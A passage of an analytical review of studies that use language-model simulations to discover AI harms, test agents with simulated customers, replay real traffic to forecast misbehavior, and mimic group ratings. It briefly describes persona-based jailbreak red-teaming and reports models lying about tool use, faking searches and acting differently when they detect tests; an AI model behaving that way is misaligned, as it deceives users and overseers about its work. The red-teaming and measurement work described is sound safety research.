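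Finally, the tool ranks the risks by who raised them. A risk's score is the sum of *C*(*s*) over the stakeholders *s* who named it, where *C* measures how central a stakeholder is in the network. Zhou and colleagues tried three measures. Degree centrality counts a role's connections. Closeness centrality measures how near the role is to all the others. Betweenness centrality measures how often the role lies on the shortest path between two others, so it favors roles that connect otherwise separate groups. The idea is that a parent who links the family to schools and technology companies, for example, will notice things that people inside each group miss.

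This ranking could work against people at the edge of the network. A role with incoming links but no outgoing ones lies on no path between two other roles, so its betweenness is zero. If the search finds applicants who stutter in its last round, they may well be in that position, and a risk that only they raise would score zero and drop to the bottom of the list. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ranking by betweenness can bring out rare harms, potentially including harms to marginalized groups. That depends on whether the model links those groups to many others, which is less likely if they seldom appear in its training data.

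### Scores for the harms that matched

Zhou and colleagues evaluated the tool on companion chatbots, which offer users conversation and emotional support. For comparison, they used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in eight workshops without a starting list. Five outside experts rated the risks for qualities such as plausibility, severity and novelty. Software then retrieved the five simulation outputs most similar to each practitioner risk, and the researchers checked by hand whether any meant the same thing. They found matches for 108 of the 244 risks (44%) and based the evaluation on those.

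The table shows some of the results, on a scale from 1 to 5. The combined score averages the qualities other than novelty.

| Method | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network ranking | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Random network, search for more roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
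| Small-world network, search for more roles, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Small-world network, search for more roles, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |

Which stakeholders the tool simulates seems to matter more than how it connects them, although Zhou and colleagues stress the shape of the network. Adding the search for stakeholders raised novelty by 1.12 points, whereas replacing a random network with a small-world one raised it by 0.26. With only the five starting roles, the small-world network scored about the same as a single prompt.

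These scores cover only the 108 matched risks and leave out the other 136, which are 56% of the risks the practitioners named. The 44% that were matched is the combined coverage of all the systems compared, including the simpler baselines, so no single system can have done better and most probably did worse. The true combined figure could be somewhat higher if the researchers missed correct matches that ranked sixth or lower in similarity.

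An average over matched risks can give a higher score to a system that finds fewer risks. Suppose one system finds 10 of the 244 risks, with an average rating of 4.0, and another finds those 10 and 90 more, with an average of 3.3. The first system scores higher despite finding 90 fewer risks. The scores in the table would be much easier to interpret if the table also gave the number of matched risks for each system.

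The method also excludes every risk that only a simulation produced. Some of those risks may be nonsense, but others may be real harms that all 45 practitioners overlooked, which a tool for discovering harms ought to find. The "novelty" score therefore reflects only how original the experts considered risks that a practitioner had also named.

The most novel risk in the published examples came from the simulated parent and scored 5 for novelty. It was that an unhealthy reliance on the chatbot could hold back a person's social development. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research describes this harm. The simulated product manager's concern, compatibility with existing systems, scored 1. Both results fit the expectation that simulated stakeholders do well at naming harms that outsiders already write about.

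### Practitioners as the standard

Even 100% coverage would have shown only that the simulation could match AI practitioners. All 45 participants had university degrees, and 27 worked or studied in computer science, AI or data science. All of them used companion chatbots, and some came from civil society groups that defend vulnerable people. But Zhou and colleagues designed the workshops to resemble the internal risk meetings of companies and public institutions, and they did not recruit participants as members of groups that the chatbot might harm.

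The simulated stakeholders have the same gap. Neither of the tool's starting lists includes a marginalized group, and the shorter one has only developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. The search can add affected people later, but the roles that Zhou and colleagues highlight for identifying novel risks are a parent, a mental health researcher, a clinical pharmacist and a policy maker. A mental health researcher may know a great deal about psychosis but still describes it as an observer.

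Two short reports that Zhou and colleagues prepared for a later experiment show the difference. Each lists twenty risks of a companion chatbot, drawn at random from the top-ranked ones. The practitioners' report says that the chatbot may exclude users with conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and that its training data may leave out minority cultures. The simulated report lists unfair advice to "some groups" without naming any. Twenty risks are too few to be conclusive, and a different draw of simulated risks might have been more specific. Still, a developer could learn whom to contact from the practitioners' report but not from the simulated one.

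### Simulated harms as a starting point for people

Zhou and colleagues used those two reports to test the more modest use, in which simulated harms help people think of their own. They recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users in 11 teams of three or four. Most had non-Western backgrounds, and 13 said that technology had already harmed them, for example through misinformation or loss of privacy. Five randomly chosen teams received the practitioners' report, and the other six received the simulated one.

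The teams then used a method called the Futures Wheel. They put the chatbot in the center and repeatedly asked, "If this occurs, what happens next?" This produced a layer of direct consequences, then two more layers, each following from the one before.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' report (5 teams) | Simulated report (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second layer | 5.2 | 8.7 |
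| Third layer | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All layers | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Teams with the simulated report named more risks in the outer layers. They also named more socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 per team compared with 2.4) and more failures of the system itself (3.5 compared with none), but slightly fewer privacy and security risks.

Zhou and colleagues call these differences significant, but they report only averages, without test statistics or the variation between teams. The overall gap of 5.5 risks per team adds up to 33 risks across the six teams, and with so few teams, one or two very productive ones could have written many of those. Eleven teams are enough to detect a very consistent difference. If each of the six teams had listed more risks than any of the five, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 462. But the averages don't show whether the difference was that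 consistent.

The comparison also lacks a group that started without a report, so the result could mean that the simulated risks stimulated people's thinking or that the practitioners' risks held it back. Part of the difference may reflect what the teams had read. The simulated report listed ten technical risks and the practitioners' report six. Several of the ten were system failures, such as crashing under heavy use, which makes it less surprising that only the teams with the simulated report went on to name system failures.

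Despite this, the experiment supports using simulation as an aid. The participants were real chatbot users, and the simulated list at least did not stop them from naming risks of their own. However, the experiment measured the number and kind of risks, not whether participants had experienced the additional ones or would have named different risks without a list.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea using stories. A language model simulated doctors, patients and other characters using an AI health product, then condensed the simulation into a five-sentence story. Forty-five people at a university had to describe the possible benefits and harms of such a product. One group got no stories, another read stories, and a third read stories and discussed them with simulated experts.

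Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. Without stories, 79% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violation of privacy. The answers were more varied with stories, and most varied with stories and discussion. Their Shannon entropy (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each type) was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types would have the same entropies. Only the group with discussion mentioned cultural harms, political and civic harms, or violence that technology makes possible.

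The increase is large, but it measures variety, not accuracy. Picking harms at random from the 17 types would give the highest possible entropy, about 4.09. The two people who classified the answers also agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the finer distinctions between types are uncertain.

Some of the variety may have come from the stories themselves. One participant said the stories had drawn attention to the "masking of feelings". In an example simulation from Zhao and colleagues, a fictional stress monitor flags a patient for possible "emotional masking (Southeast Asian expression style)". This could help a reader see that such a product might misjudge people from other cultures. It could equally teach the reader a stereotype about Southeast Asians, and counting types of harm does not distinguish between these effects. Most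 participants had technical backgrounds, and Zhao and colleagues leave tests with patients and clinicians to later work.

### Students in place of patients and applicants

ECHO, a framework by Tantalaki and colleagues, also fills in a grid of stakeholders and failures, and it names marginalized groups among the stakeholders. The grid's columns are five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, for example when the training data leave out part of the population or a company uses the system for a purpose it wasn't built for. The researchers applied ECHO to hiring and disease diagnosis.

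GPT-4 was first asked who has a stake in an AI system that screens job candidates. The prompt included an example about bank loans that mentioned ethnic minorities and women. GPT-4 listed 13 stakeholders, including the applicants' families, labor unions, and applicants from historically marginalized groups, "e.g., women, racial/ethnic minorities, disabled applicants". It added disabled applicants without being prompted to. This is one answer to one question, but it suggests that a model can name disability as a category when an example mentions other marginalized groups.

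To keep the survey manageable, the researchers afterward cut the 13 stakeholders to four: applicants, marginalized applicant groups, developers and the company. This removed the families and merged all marginalized applicants into a single role. In the hiring case, a wheelchair user, an immigrant with an accent and a man who stutters would share that role, although a screener that analyzes speech affects them very differently.

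The survey combined four roles, five biases and two domains into 40 vignettes. It was given to 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and other technical subjects. After an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm, each student judged two vignettes, choosing up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40 vignettes.

Tantalaki and colleagues did not report how far GPT-4 and the students agreed. They pooled the two sets of answers and left the comparison to future work. GPT-4 gave about one of the roughly 16 answers to each vignette, too few to show up in the results, so ECHO's findings are almost entirely the students' opinions.

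When the role was an applicant, the most common answer was usually the loss of an opportunity, which 72% chose for two of the biases. For marginalized patients, 79% chose stereotyping when the system relied on poor proxies, which are indirect measures of what it should be measuring. Unlike for individuals, the questionnaire's only options for marginalized groups were representational harms, such as stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, or no harm. Nobody could answer that marginalized applicants would lose jobs or that marginalized patients would get sicker. A developer who reads the grid could easily mistake the absence of these harms for a finding.

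Even with better options, the exercise could not have tested whether students can discover harms themselves, because the vignettes already describe what is wrong with the system and often who suffers. One describes software that rejects qualified women and people from smaller towns, and the student only has to classify the result. Tantalaki and colleagues state that students' perceptions cannot replace the knowledge of people in the roles. Some of the students had presumably applied for jobs or been ill, and some may have belonged to a marginalized group, but the survey asked them to imagine a role and did not select them for experience of it.

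### Personas as attackers

Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful output before its release, also use persona prompts. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as a particular person might phrase them. Some personas were experts in attacking models, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. The personas raised the share of attempts that got an unsafe reply (the attack success rate) compared with an established automated method, and the prompts remained about as varied.

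These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they do not show who is harmed. Their personas play the attacker, while a simulated stakeholder is supposed to represent the person who bears the consequences. The harms were also chosen before the personas. Deng and colleagues started from an existing collection of harmful requests, and when their tool generated personas automatically, it kept those that best suited the request. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, so no member of an affected group helped decide what counted as unsafe. People targeted by stereotypes can run such tests themselves, and they are better able to recognize which replies would hurt them.

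### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares a simulated list with one written by a marginalized community. Zhou and colleagues say workshops with vulnerable and directly affected people are an important next step for validating their tool. For the hiring screener, such a comparison could be fairly small. Two separate panels of applicants who stutter would each list harms before seeing anything from a simulation. The share of one panel's harms that the other also listed would show how much agreement to expect between people who share the experience, and so how high a simulation could reasonably score.

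The researchers would then compare the panels' lists with the simulation's. Harms that a panel named but the simulation missed are its blind spots, and the most worrying would be those that both panels named. The researchers would take harms that appeared only in the simulation's list back to the panels, whose members could reject the ones that make no sense to them and might recognize others they hadn't thought to mention. If the panels couldn't tell whether a harm was real, as with a fault hidden in the scoring software, the employer would have to test the system.

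## Simulated users and simulated deployments compared with real use

A list of harms can't show whether a system works for a given person. Testing that requires someone to use the system, and developers often have a language model do it. Much of this testing is of agents, language models that take actions for a user, such as changing an order. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, a simulated user plays the customer and chats with the agent about a task. Software then checks whether the agent made the right changes to the shop's records. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave the same tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

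To choose 18 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, the researchers first had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each task. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible simulated success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). In one of the harder tasks, the customer has won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything she ordered, with the shoes still in her size. Each participant played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that neither the people nor the model would imitate a scripted character.

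The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each combination of dialect and age group had about 40 people, except that only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. About 40 people aged 18 to 34 also took part from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria.

### Calibration error

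A simulated user could match people's average success and still be wrong about which tasks go well. To capture this, Seshadri and colleagues calculate a calibration error:

Calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level. The result is in percentage points, and 0 means that the agent's success rate is the same with simulated users as with people at every level. When calculated for one group, it is a form of subgroup error.

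In an invented example with only two levels, each with half of the attempts, it works like this:

| | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 20% | 80% | 50% | |
| Group A | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 |
| Group B | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |

The simulation matches Group A's average exactly, but its calibration error is twice as high for Group A as for Group B. The simulated user predicts Group B's experience better, even though the agent serves Group B worse.

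The real figures are somewhat too high, for two reasons. First, the simulated rates come from only five runs per task. A simulated user that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task then counts as having a 0% success rate. A second batch of identical simulated users would do better than 0%, and so would show some error too. Second, the formula uses absolute differences, so random variation in a small group adds to the error instead of cancelling out. Comparisons between groups of similar size are therefore safer than any single figure.

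### Who the generic customer resembles

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
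| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customers' average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is within a point of the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but almost 11 points too high for AAVE speakers and almost 17 points too high for those aged 55 and over. A company that validated its simulated customer only on White speakers of Standard American English would conclude that the simulated average was accurate.

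The 11.2-point gap between the two American groups was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. It grew from about 8 points among the youngest participants to about 19 among the oldest. The study can't establish that dialect caused the gap, because the groups also differed in race and probably in other unmeasured ways. The agent's mistakes do suggest misunderstanding, however. With AAVE speakers, it took the right kind of action with the wrong details (such as exchanging an item for the wrong version) in 39.0% of attempts, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% for simulated customers.

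Differences in success between countries were not significant. The success rate of Indian participants was only three points below that of young speakers of Standard American English, but their calibration error was as high as that for young AAVE speakers. In all three countries outside the United States, the simulation overestimated success on easy tasks. The researchers did not test the differences in calibration error for significance, so the ranking of the countries by error is tentative.

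The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of nearly 9 points is not much smaller than the gap between the two American groups. Seshadri and colleagues point out that part of it may have come from newer models having seen the benchmark in training.

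Success here means the agent passed an automatic check, and people often disagree with that check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover airlines as well as retail, and then asked them how it had gone. The participants judged 70.6% of the attempts that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failed or only partly successful. The gap between AAVE speakers and other Americans could therefore be larger or smaller if success were measured by whether customers thought they got what they wanted.

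### Would a persona have helped?

Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same generic customer and did not try an AAVE persona. Their main results therefore show what default testing misses, but not what would happen if a developer used a persona prompt to simulate an older AAVE speaker.

The researchers did try personas for the other three countries, each with a common first name and a large city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, barely changed for Nigeria (up 0.5) and rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Even the improvement for India is hard to interpret, because the personas moved the agent's success rate further from the real one. The agent succeeded 55.6% of the time with the Indian personas, 50% with the generic customer and 46.2% with real Indian participants. Calibration error could still fall because the researchers re-sorted the tasks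 into difficulty levels after each simulation.

In another experiment, the researchers told the simulated customers to use expressions such as "please" and "thank you" sparingly. The simulated customers had used them in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as people did. With the new instruction, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, so some of this is probably noise. Still, one would expect this kind of trade-off when a single simulated customer stands in for groups that behave differently.

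*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) later tested dialect without personas, by rewriting requests to email assistants with documented grammatical features of Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. A rule-based program made the changes without altering names, dates or meaning. On one set of tasks, the assistant's 52.7% success rate fell by 14.7 points for Indian English and 8.7 for Singapore English, while Black South African English made no difference. Phrasing a request as a hint lowered the rate by 22.4 points.

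Unlike the study with people, this design changes only the wording, so only the wording can explain the drop. But the program applied every feature wherever it could, whereas a real speaker may use only some of them, and only some of the time. Chen and colleagues describe the rewrites as stress tests and make no claims about speakers. An employer could use such a test to learn whether a screener is sensitive to Indian English, but not how often it would fail Indian applicants.

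A persona can also specify how someone writes. In *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova et al., 2026), a sociolinguist defined eight kinds of simulated customer by how often they hedge, ask questions or use filler words. With most of the models tested, these definitions made the customers easier to tell apart than descriptions such as "anxious" or "frustrated" did. However, the customers did not necessarily sound natural, and the researchers did not compare them with real people. None of the eight represents a dialect group, though the method could be extended to one if someone first measured how its members write to customer service.

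A persona can also change behavior in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares people and simulated users on tasks in a virtual world. Success rates ranged from 50% to 79% across human groups of different skill, and from 25% to 100% across the simulated groups. By contrast, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated customers understated real differences between groups. A developer who found a gap between two simulated groups would therefore have to check its size by testing real people.

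### Users who are too easy to serve

Simulated users also differ from people in general. This matters for harm because a system often fails people when they are unclear, impatient or mistaken. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 models playing the same customers. The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time and did better with most general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The models wrote long, polite messages and gave their details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tended to try another approach politely, while people were more likely to complain.

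The researchers then wrote a persona prompt based on these differences. It made some of the simulated customers' habits more human, but calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this as a small first experiment, and it doesn't rule out a better prompt. They had one mostly English-speaking American sample and did not report results by group, so the study can't show whether the simulated customers were especially unlike AAVE speakers.

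Simulated users can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures and the customer alone for 62.2%. With simulated customers, the figures were 48.9% and 40.0%. A customer's failure could be an ambiguous request or an instruction followed only in part. An agent could have prevented some of these failures by asking a good question at the right moment, and the person still ends up with the wrong order even if a developer dismisses the failure as user error.

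Both studies asked people to act out somebody else's shopping problem, whereas *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) started from conversations that people had held with chatbots for their own purposes. Its evaluation framework, realsim, uses about 1,000 of these conversations in 16 areas, including health, finance and job applications. A model summarizes what each user wanted, a simulated user pursues the same goal with a chatbot, and the researchers compare the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, including message length, errors, emotion, feedback, and what users disclose about themselves.

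Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when its prompt described it only as "a human user". Simulated users also gave far more praise and disclosed more about their plans, their past and the people in their lives. The prompt included a reminder that people make typos and don't explain everything at the start. GPT-5.2 made errors at about the human rate, but it still wrote and disclosed too much.

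More specific personas made disclosure less realistic. For a conversation about managing diabetes, for example, the persona might be "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes". The table shows the distance between what real and simulated users disclosed, where 0 means identical distributions.

| Model playing the user | Generic persona | Persona written for the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6 | 77.7 |
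| GPT-5.2 | 58.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages, did much better at 22.7, although some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. The comparison is also a little unfair to all the simulated users, because the summaries left out personal details and the models had to invent some. The result still matters for the hiring case, because a real applicant may not mention her stutter. A system that works well only when applicants disclose a disability could pass the simulated test and fail her. Liu and colleagues studied only English conversations and had no demographic data, so they could not compare groups either.

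A simulation can also miss differences in where people go wrong, even when the task is a single click. In a first-click test, participants see a picture of a web page or app and click where they would start a task. *What Would GPT Click*, by Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), uses twelve such tests that organizations had run for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. GPT-4.1 received the same pictures and questions, plus a list of places to click, and estimated how many participants would choose each.

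The place where the model predicted the most clicks was also people's top choice in 71% of tasks, which might be good enough for a designer who only wants to know whether most people will find the right button. But the overall distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks, and the true share may be higher, since a small test can fail to detect a difference. People clicked on nine different places per task on average, and the model predicted clicks on about five. It tended to predict nearly all the clicks on one place whose label resembled the wording of the task. It missed people who misread a label and people who couldn't find the information and went to the contact page, and a company would want to know about both groups before release.

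When GPT-4.1 instead played the participants one at a time, the distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96% of tasks, and almost every persona clicked on the same place. This fits the earlier finding that a model describes a range of answers better than it produces that range. Detailed descriptions of the sample worked no better than vague ones, and GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely but didn't match people any better overall. Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, whose platform organizations use to test designs on people, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their results agree with those from researchers without that interest.

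The same lack of variety appears in medical consultations, where a mistake could harm someone's health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people and then simulated patients consulted a language model about a medical scenario and decided what care to seek. In 26 of 30 sets of ten simulated consultations, either all ten patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Simulated patients did better than people on average, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong.

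### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can avoid inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes conversations with a model already in use and replays them with the one it plans to release. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, after removing identifying details. Keep the conversation up to and including each message, and delete the rest.
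2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model label each reply for known kinds of misbehavior. The share with each label is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same labels to real traffic and compare.

The new model therefore receives real typos, half-explained requests and dialects as often as they occur in real use. It is also less likely to recognize a test and behave differently as a result. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

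Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows some of these forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Rate with the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
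| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if the model had searched for information.)

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 correctly (92%), while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted 7 correctly (54%).

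Replay did less well at estimating the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than a baseline that assumes each rate will stay the same as with the previous model. It beat the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, mostly those whose rates changed a lot. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product, not to changes in what users wrote, so better engineering may reduce them.

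Agents are harder to replay, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to change real orders or files. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, copies of the relevant code, and records of the tools' earlier responses. When a model compared a real record with a simulated one, it picked out the real one only about half the time, no better than guessing. The test used programming work by OpenAI's own employees, so the result may not carry over to a shop's customers.

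Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. In predicting which of two models would misbehave more, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are useful for rough comparisons, but they wouldn't reveal a modest change in a particular kind of harm.

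### People a replay leaves out

The forecasts are for kinds of misbehavior, not groups of users. The rate for hate covers abuse of any protected group, so it could stay the same while abuse of one group doubled and abuse of another fell. The results also wouldn't show whether the new model misunderstands AAVE speakers more often than other people, as GPT-4o apparently did in the shop.

A developer could partly fix this by sorting the replayed messages by language or dialect. But OpenAI removed identifying details to protect users, and guessing someone's race or disability from their messages would undo some of that protection. Measuring harm to small groups also requires very large samples. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from a particular group, the roughly 700,000 conversations sampled for GPT-5.4 include about 700 of theirs. At the overall rate for hate, the expected number of cases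 among those 700 is about 0.3, and even a rate ten times higher would give fewer than three. Deliberately sampling more of that group's conversations would help, if the developer could find them.

Some people are missing from the traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, along with temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who gave up on ChatGPT because it kept misunderstanding them appear only in older traffic, if at all, and people who were never able to use it don't appear. A simulated user can represent someone who has never used the product, even if badly. Replay also regenerates only one reply to the user's recorded words, so it can't show what a person would do after the new model misunderstood her.

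Replaying past conversations also doesn't help with a new kind of product. An employer about to introduce its first AI interview has no earlier ones to replay, and conversations with ChatGPT would be a poor substitute.

Replay also can't include affected people who take no part in the conversation. When a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank ten CVs, the applicants appear only as text. Most such conversations would probably be missing from OpenAI's study, because CVs are usually sent as attachments and the researchers excluded conversations with attachments. They also excluded traffic from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If such a conversation were included, the new model would rank the applicants again, but none of the study's 20 categories covers an unfair ranking.

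## Judging how harmful something is: ratings by real and simulated groups

People often disagree about whether something is harmful, sometimes along group lines. The feedback in the ACLU's complaint, which advised a Deaf applicant to "practice active listening", might seem bland to a hearing recruiter and insulting to a Deaf reader. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations can't show such a difference, because a model applied a single definition of hate or harassment for everyone.

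To test whether a model can judge harm as different groups do, researchers ask people with known backgrounds to rate the same material. They then ask the model to rate it as a member of each group and compare the ratings. As with any severity rating, someone has already found the material, so this tests only whether the model can judge how bad it is and for whom.

### Ratings from people of known backgrounds

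The standard source of such ratings is DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. In an example given by Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *From Fallback to Frontline*, a parent writes that a 14-year-old son has sneaked out and taken the car, and that he will get the belt when he comes home. The chatbot replies that it isn't picking up on the parent's vibe. Some people might call the reply unsafe because it ignores a threat to a child, while others might call it harmless nonsense.

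One version of DICES has 350 conversations, and the same 123 people judged whether the chatbot's last reply in each was harmful, not harmful or unclear. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report agreement of 0.24 among the raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With 123 ratings per conversation, researchers can study this disagreement instead of averaging it away. But the raters fall into 48 combinations of gender, race, age and education, with fewer than three people in each on average. Disability isn't among those traits, so the dataset can't show how applicants who stutter would rate the replies.

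### Measuring the distance between two sets of ratings

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested persona prompts on similar ratings. They left out DICES because it has three answer options, and used three datasets with five-point ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite work emails are, and how intimate tweets are. In these datasets, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, about six per text. The 23 models, all open, were eleven pairs of base and post-trained versions and one model that came only in a post-trained version.

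The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers, and compared these probabilities with a group's ratings using the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If each set of ratings is represented as piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the amount of earth one has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go.

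In one example, four women rated a comment that told politicians to stop deciding what women can do with their bodies. Two gave it a 1 (not offensive at all), one a 3 and one a 5. The table compares their ratings with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing a woman.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model's probabilities | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
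| Women, this rating or lower | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Model, this rating or lower | 84% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 34 | 47 | 24 | 25 | 0 |

The differences add up to 130 percentage points, so a rating has to move 1.3 points on average. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4 points, so Occhipinti and colleagues convert the 1.3 points to a similarity score of 1 − 1.3/4, or about 0.67. Unlike a mean, the score reflects differences in spread. Four men rated the same comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, which gives the same mean as the women's ratings (2.5).

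### Whom persona prompts helped and whom they hurt

When given no persona, most models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and they matched people with a college degree best. They matched men and women equally well. A developer who uses a model as a neutral judge of harm is therefore getting ratings that are closer to those of some groups than others.

Persona prompts did not correct this. In the post-trained models, they made almost no difference on average, but the effect varied by group. When a model was told to answer as a member of a particular group, its ratings moved slightly closer to that group's ratings if the group was men, White people or people with a high school or college education. They moved further away if it was women, Asian people, people with graduate degrees or, most of all, Black people.

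The losses were largest for offensiveness, the closest of the three tasks to judging harm. Similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women and for Asian raters, and 0.087 for Black women. For Black women, this means the average rating was about a third of a point further from where it should have been (0.087 × 4 ≈ 0.35). On intimacy, only Black raters had a reliable loss, of 0.018, and on politeness there was no loss for any minority group.

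Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings differ from the overall average, then compared this with how far the group's persona moved the model's ratings. The table shows their figures converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the persona (post-trained models) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.24 | +0.42 |
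| Black people | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian people | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| White people | −0.07 | −0.10 |

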